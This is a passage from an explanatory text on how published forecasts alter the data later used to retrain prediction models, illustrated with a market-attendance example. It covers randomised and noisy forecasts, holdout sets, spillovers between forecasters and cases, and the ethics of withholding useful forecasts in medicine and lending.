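which is the average outcome Y for cases with features x if someone sets the forecast to ŷ. At the original market, this is 10 + 0.5ŷ. Developers who know it can subtract the forecast's effect from a count of 15 thousand and recover the 10 thousand people who would have come anyway. They could also calculate that a forecast of 20 thousand would come true.

A model that doesn't account for the published forecasts makes an error when they change. If the developers train it while the market publishes a forecast of 10 thousand, it predicts that 15 thousand people will come. If the market then publishes 20 thousand, 20 thousand come, and the squared error is 25 (counting people in thousands). Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this squared error grows with the square of the feedback strength and the square of the difference between the two forecasts.

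#### Why the record may not be enough

Suppose that without a forecast, 6 thousand people would come in wet weeks and 14 thousand in dry ones. The market always publishes exactly those figures, and b = 0.5, so 9 thousand people come in wet weeks and 21 thousand in dry ones. Three explanations fit these records perfectly, but they predict different attendance if the market published 10 thousand in a dry week.

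| Explanation | Crowd with a forecast of 10 in a dry week |
|---|---|
| Weather sets the base of 6 or 14, and half the forecast is added | 19 |
| The crowd is 1.5 times the forecast, and weather has no separate effect | 15 |
| Weather sets the crowd at 9 or 21, and the forecast has no effect | 21 |

Only the first explanation is true, but more weeks of the same data would not reveal this, because the weather always determines the forecast. In a simulation of the same problem, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that ordinary training led to the second explanation. The resulting model predicted the effects of new forecasts worse than a model that had no record of the forecasts.

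They identify three situations in which developers can separate the effects:

1. **The forecasts include some randomness.** If the market sometimes publishes 12 and sometimes 16 in dry weeks, the crowds average 20 and 22, so each extra thousand in the forecast brings 500 people. This works only for forecasts that the market had some chance of publishing in that kind of week.
2. **The forecasts follow a more complicated pattern than the direct effect of the features.** Suppose attendance without a forecast rises in a straight line with temperature, while the forecasts follow a curve. If forecasts affect attendance in proportion to their size, any curve in attendance must come from them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this overparameterization.
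3. **The forecasts come in separate categories.** If the market publishes only "quiet" or "busy", weeks just above and just below the cutoff are almost identical apart from the label. A jump in attendance at the cutoff then measures the label's effect.

Randomness requires the fewest assumptions. The argument from complexity fails if people avoid the market on very hot days, because attendance then follows a curve even if the forecasts have no effect. The jump at a cutoff shows the label's effect only near that cutoff, unless the label adds the same number of visitors in every kind of week.

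Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested all three situations with census records and simulated feedback. In each, the model that used recorded forecasts was about as accurate as one trained directly on data from the new forecasts. The tests were favourable because the researchers designed the feedback to meet their own conditions. They recommend changing a deployed model gradually, since the method relies more heavily on its assumptions when changes are large. They also note that the method needs a record of the forecasts people received, which standard datasets rarely include.

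#### How much randomness developers need

Wager and colleagues propose adding a small random number to each published prediction and checking whether it affects the model's later predictions. Because the number is random, any systematic effect must be feedback. Developers don't need to know how the feedback travels, which helps in a large company where many models use one another's outputs. They also don't need to switch a model off to see what happens without it, which may be impossible when other software needs its predictions.

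The measurement becomes more precise as the added noise grows relative to the natural variation. At the original market, the typical error in an estimate of b is

weekly variation / (size of the added noise × √number of weeks).

With weekly variation of 2 thousand, randomly shifting each forecast up or down by a thousand would take 400 weeks to reduce the typical error in the feedback estimate to 0.1. Shifts of 5 thousand would take only 16 weeks, but every forecast would be off by 5 thousand. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes the same trade-off between measuring feedback and publishing good predictions.

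Large services can use much less noise. Wager and colleagues tested their method on search engine logs, with about 50,000 cases for the feedback test. They added artificial feedback to the logs and recovered its general shape. This shows that the method can detect an effect of that size, but it does not measure how much feedback the search engine really had.

Small amounts of noise also leave the total effect uncertain. If the market varies its forecast between 14 and 16 thousand, the results show how an extra thousand in the forecast changes attendance within that range. To calculate what attendance would have been without a forecast, the developers must assume that the same relationship holds down to zero, and that publishing nothing has the same effect as publishing zero. Traders who saw a forecast of zero would probably stay at home. Withholding the forecast for a few weeks would test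 these assumptions directly.

Carry-over requires a longer record. With m = 0.2, raising one week's forecast by 1,000 brings 500 more people that week, 100 the next, 20 the week after and so on, for a total of 625. A model that uses only the current week's forecast misses a fifth of the effect.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, consider the simpler question of whether forecasts have any effect. Before deploying a model, they assign yes-or-no predictions at random and compare the outcomes in the two groups. If the outcome occurs with probability p₀ after a "no" and p₁ after a "yes", the number of cases needed in each group is about

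3.84 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²].

This gives 46 cases per group for probabilities of 30% and 50%, and about 4,100 for 30% and 32%. Even at these sizes, the test would detect the effect only about half the time, because the expected difference is at the threshold for significance. In their simulations, 10,000 cases per group were still too few to detect the smallest effects. The test also assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way. If they help some people and harm others equally, the averages may show no difference.

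#### Recording what people did in response

Developers can avoid estimating a forecast's effect by making a separate forecast for each possible response, as Boeken and colleagues do. In one example, a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. If distancing always prevents an outbreak and there is always an outbreak without it, any forecast that gives only one probability will be wrong. The paired forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever anyone publishes.

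Where such forecasts are reliable, a predictor can learn to make them from every round's data, but developers must record the response as well as the outcome. At the market, the response is how much stock the traders brought.

### Other predictors and neighbouring cases

A withheld week is clean only if other forecasters are silent too. Take the earlier example of two companies that forecast the same market, where each extra thousand in either forecast brings 500 visitors. Suppose the first company now trains only on weeks when it withheld its own forecast, while the second still trains on every week. Their stable forecasts satisfy

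first = 10 + 0.5 × second

second = 10 + 0.5 × first + 0.5 × second.

The first company's forecast settles at 40 thousand and the second's at 60 thousand. The first company never trains on a week affected by its own forecast for that week, but its forecast still ends up four times as high as attendance would be without any forecasts. If both companies withhold forecasts, but in different weeks, both forecasts settle at 20 thousand. The forecasts settle at 10 thousand only if the companies agree to withhold them in the same weeks.

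Agreement may be impossible when the other forecaster is an earlier version of the model or belongs to another department. Data from before deployment can also be skewed by people acting on their own predictions. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that doctors may have given aspirin to some women in the original pre-eclampsia data because they already suspected a high risk. Those women's outcomes would make the risk look lower, even though no score had influenced their treatment.

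Influence can also spread from one case to another. If the market hides its forecast from a randomly chosen tenth of traders, the other nine tenths still stock up, and everyone sees the larger crowd. If traders have equal effects, attendance in thousands is 10 + 0.45 × forecast, and retraining on it leads to a forecast of 18.2 thousand instead of 20 thousand. The market has to withhold the forecast from all traders at once, because the crowd responds to them together.

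In a hospital, doctors may learn from the score which symptoms matter and use that knowledge for patients in the holdout set. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some doctors only to holdout patients, but this doesn't help if those doctors remember what they learned from earlier scores. The researchers would then treat the lasting change in practice as one of the ways the world has changed, so the next score would describe the risk to patients whose doctors had already learned from the last one.

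Mendler-Dünner and colleagues warn that such spillovers also affect estimates from recorded forecasts. Changing one person's forecast can have a different effect from deploying a new model for everyone. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) identifies another link between cases when comparing patients on either side of a treatment cutoff. Each patient's outcome can change the model or the cutoff, and therefore how doctors treat later patients.

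### The ethics of withholding a useful forecast

The better a forecast is, the more someone loses by going without it. In the pre-eclampsia example, the women in the holdout set get less accurately targeted treatment, while the updated score benefits women who become pregnant later. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that having no holdout set can still be worse, because everyone then gets an increasingly inaccurate score. Their calculation assumes that one patient's loss can be weighed against another's gain. They accept that if leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable, developers must settle for a less accurate score.

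The case for withholding forecasts is stronger when ordinary practice already works well and mistakes are not life-threatening, as in Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' example of tooth decay. It is also stronger when nobody knows whether the forecast helps, because withholding it at random provides the comparison needed to find out. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' example of cancer patients shows that even an accurate forecast can do harm.

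Random forecasts are harder to justify than missing ones, because a random score may mislead a doctor who could otherwise rely on ordinary judgement. In lending, random predictions could lead to random interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that regulation prevents lenders from experimenting in this way. Adding a small amount of noise to forecasts is easier to justify, but it takes longer to reveal an effect.

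The remedies also differ in which of the four routes into later data they address. The table includes the policing example's correction for selective recording, which weights each record by its chance of selection.

| Remedy | Changed outcomes | Changed lasting conditions | Missing cases | Forecasts entered as outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train only on data from before deployment | Keeps them out | Keeps them out | Avoids them | Keeps them out |
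| Train on withheld cases | Keeps them out if other forecasters are silent | Reduces their effect, more so after longer breaks | Avoids them if people act and record the result without a forecast | Keeps them out if there is no forecast to copy |
| Record forecasts and learn their effect | Corrects for them if the effect can be separated | Corrects for them only if the record includes earlier forecasts | No help | Corrects for them if the records label the copies |
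| Weight records by their chance of selection | No help | No help | Corrects for them if every case had some chance of selection | No help |
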